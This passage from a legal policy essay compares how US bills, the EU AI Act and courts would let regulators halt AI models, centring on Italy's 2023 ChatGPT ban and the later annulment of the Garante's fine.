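The Secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could order a halt without most of the testing system in place. Such an order would rest on much the same thin evidence as an emergency injunction, but a court would review it under a more deferential standard.

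*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". Due process doesn't always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the company could quickly ask for relief afterwards.

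Unless Congress writes special rules into the final law, the Administrative Procedure Act will govern challenges to a blocked release. A court could postpone the agency's order while it heard the case, using much the same test as for a stay of an injunction. Under a licensing system, the agency would also generally have to give written notice and a chance to comply before suspending a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety required faster action. An agency that thinks a model is dangerous will nearly always invoke the public safety exception, so the courts would have to decide how much evidence it needs.

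The July version of FRONTIER combined an agency with ordinary lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a separate bill from the same month would require developers to build in a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A kill switch would be just as useful to a judge, who could order a shutdown knowing the company could carry it out.

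None of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. This lets states protect their residents if the federal regulator is weak, but a company could get federal approval for a model and still face an injunction from a county court in Florida. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring state judges to consider the regulator's test results without treating them as conclusive.

### What the European Commission can order

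The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

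Under the Act, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can demand measures against a systemic risk. Oddly, its power to withdraw a model has no such condition of its own and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". EU judges would probably fill the gap with their general rule that a measure must be proportionate. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have difficulty using it to stop a training run.

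A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The challenge doesn't suspend the decision. To get a suspension, the developer must show that its case has some substance, that it needs urgent protection from serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. EU judges usually treat financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position.

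Technology companies have found the test hard to meet. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without its media player and to give competitors technical information. The president of what is now the General Court thought Microsoft's arguments had some substance, but refused to suspend the decision because Microsoft hadn't proved serious and irreparable harm. In 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed this the following March. It accepted that publication could do Amazon irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in the new law.

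On complex technical questions, EU judges look for clear errors and check that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion. They are stricter about whether a regulator has acted within its legal powers. In 2007, the EU court upheld most of the Commission's decision against Microsoft but struck out the plan for an independent trustee to inspect the company's source code at Microsoft's expense, because the Commission had no power to delegate its own investigative role. An American judge had approved a somewhat similar committee for Microsoft five years earlier.

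### The Italian case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the fullest example of a regulator stopping an AI product and then defending its decisions in court. On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about it in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, acted alone under an urgent procedure and temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month, and the board did so on April 8.

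The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply. The order banned only the use of data, but OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that Stanzione had not explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for the board to meet. Rule 65(b) would have required those reasons in an American court order.

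The board met OpenAI's executives by video on April 5 and received two letters from the company over the next two days. In *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), Garante Privacy then listed nine measures and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by April 30. These included a notice explaining how OpenAI used people's data for training, a form for objecting to that use, and an age gate based on the age users entered. A plan for stronger age checks was due by May 31. OpenAI restored the service on April 28.

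These terms suited engineers because they were specific, put the easy tasks first and allowed for technical limits. If OpenAI couldn't correct a false statement about someone, for example, it could delete the person's data instead, although whether anyone can delete a person's data from a trained model is a separate question. The terms didn't require the authority to prove much about how ChatGPT worked. OpenAI could have challenged the April order in court within 60 days, but by then it was negotiating its return to the country.

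The authority fared worse in the slower, more careful part of the case. In a decision dated November 2, 2024, and published that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign (Chiara 2025). OpenAI asked the civil court in Rome to annul both. On March 21, 2025, the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The campaign was suspended automatically. The guarantee came from the company resisting the order, unlike the bond an American plaintiff posts.

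A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla needed only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds for overturning it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company that operates across borders from a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Italian regulator opened formal proceedings. Colla held that the Italian regulator should have handed the case to the Irish one at that point.

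The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024 and needed to transfer only the continuing ones. Colla relied on an opinion in which the EU's privacy regulators said that any pending case should move unless the first authority had already reached a final decision. She also pointed out that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the violations in detail before it could decide which authority had the power to examine them. Her reasoning on that point is persuasive, although it means a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening a subsidiary.

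The judgment therefore does not address whether OpenAI broke the law. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this after the full reasons came out in May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes enforcement as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". After three years, no court had tested the authority's claims about training data, age checks or accuracy.

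Colla noted that the GDPR lets a national authority take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people, even if another country's regulator is in charge. The Garante might therefore still be able to issue an emergency order like its 2023 one, if it could justify the urgency. For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids the kind of dispute in which the Garante lost its fine, because only the Commission can enforce the makers' obligations, wherever in the EU they open an office.
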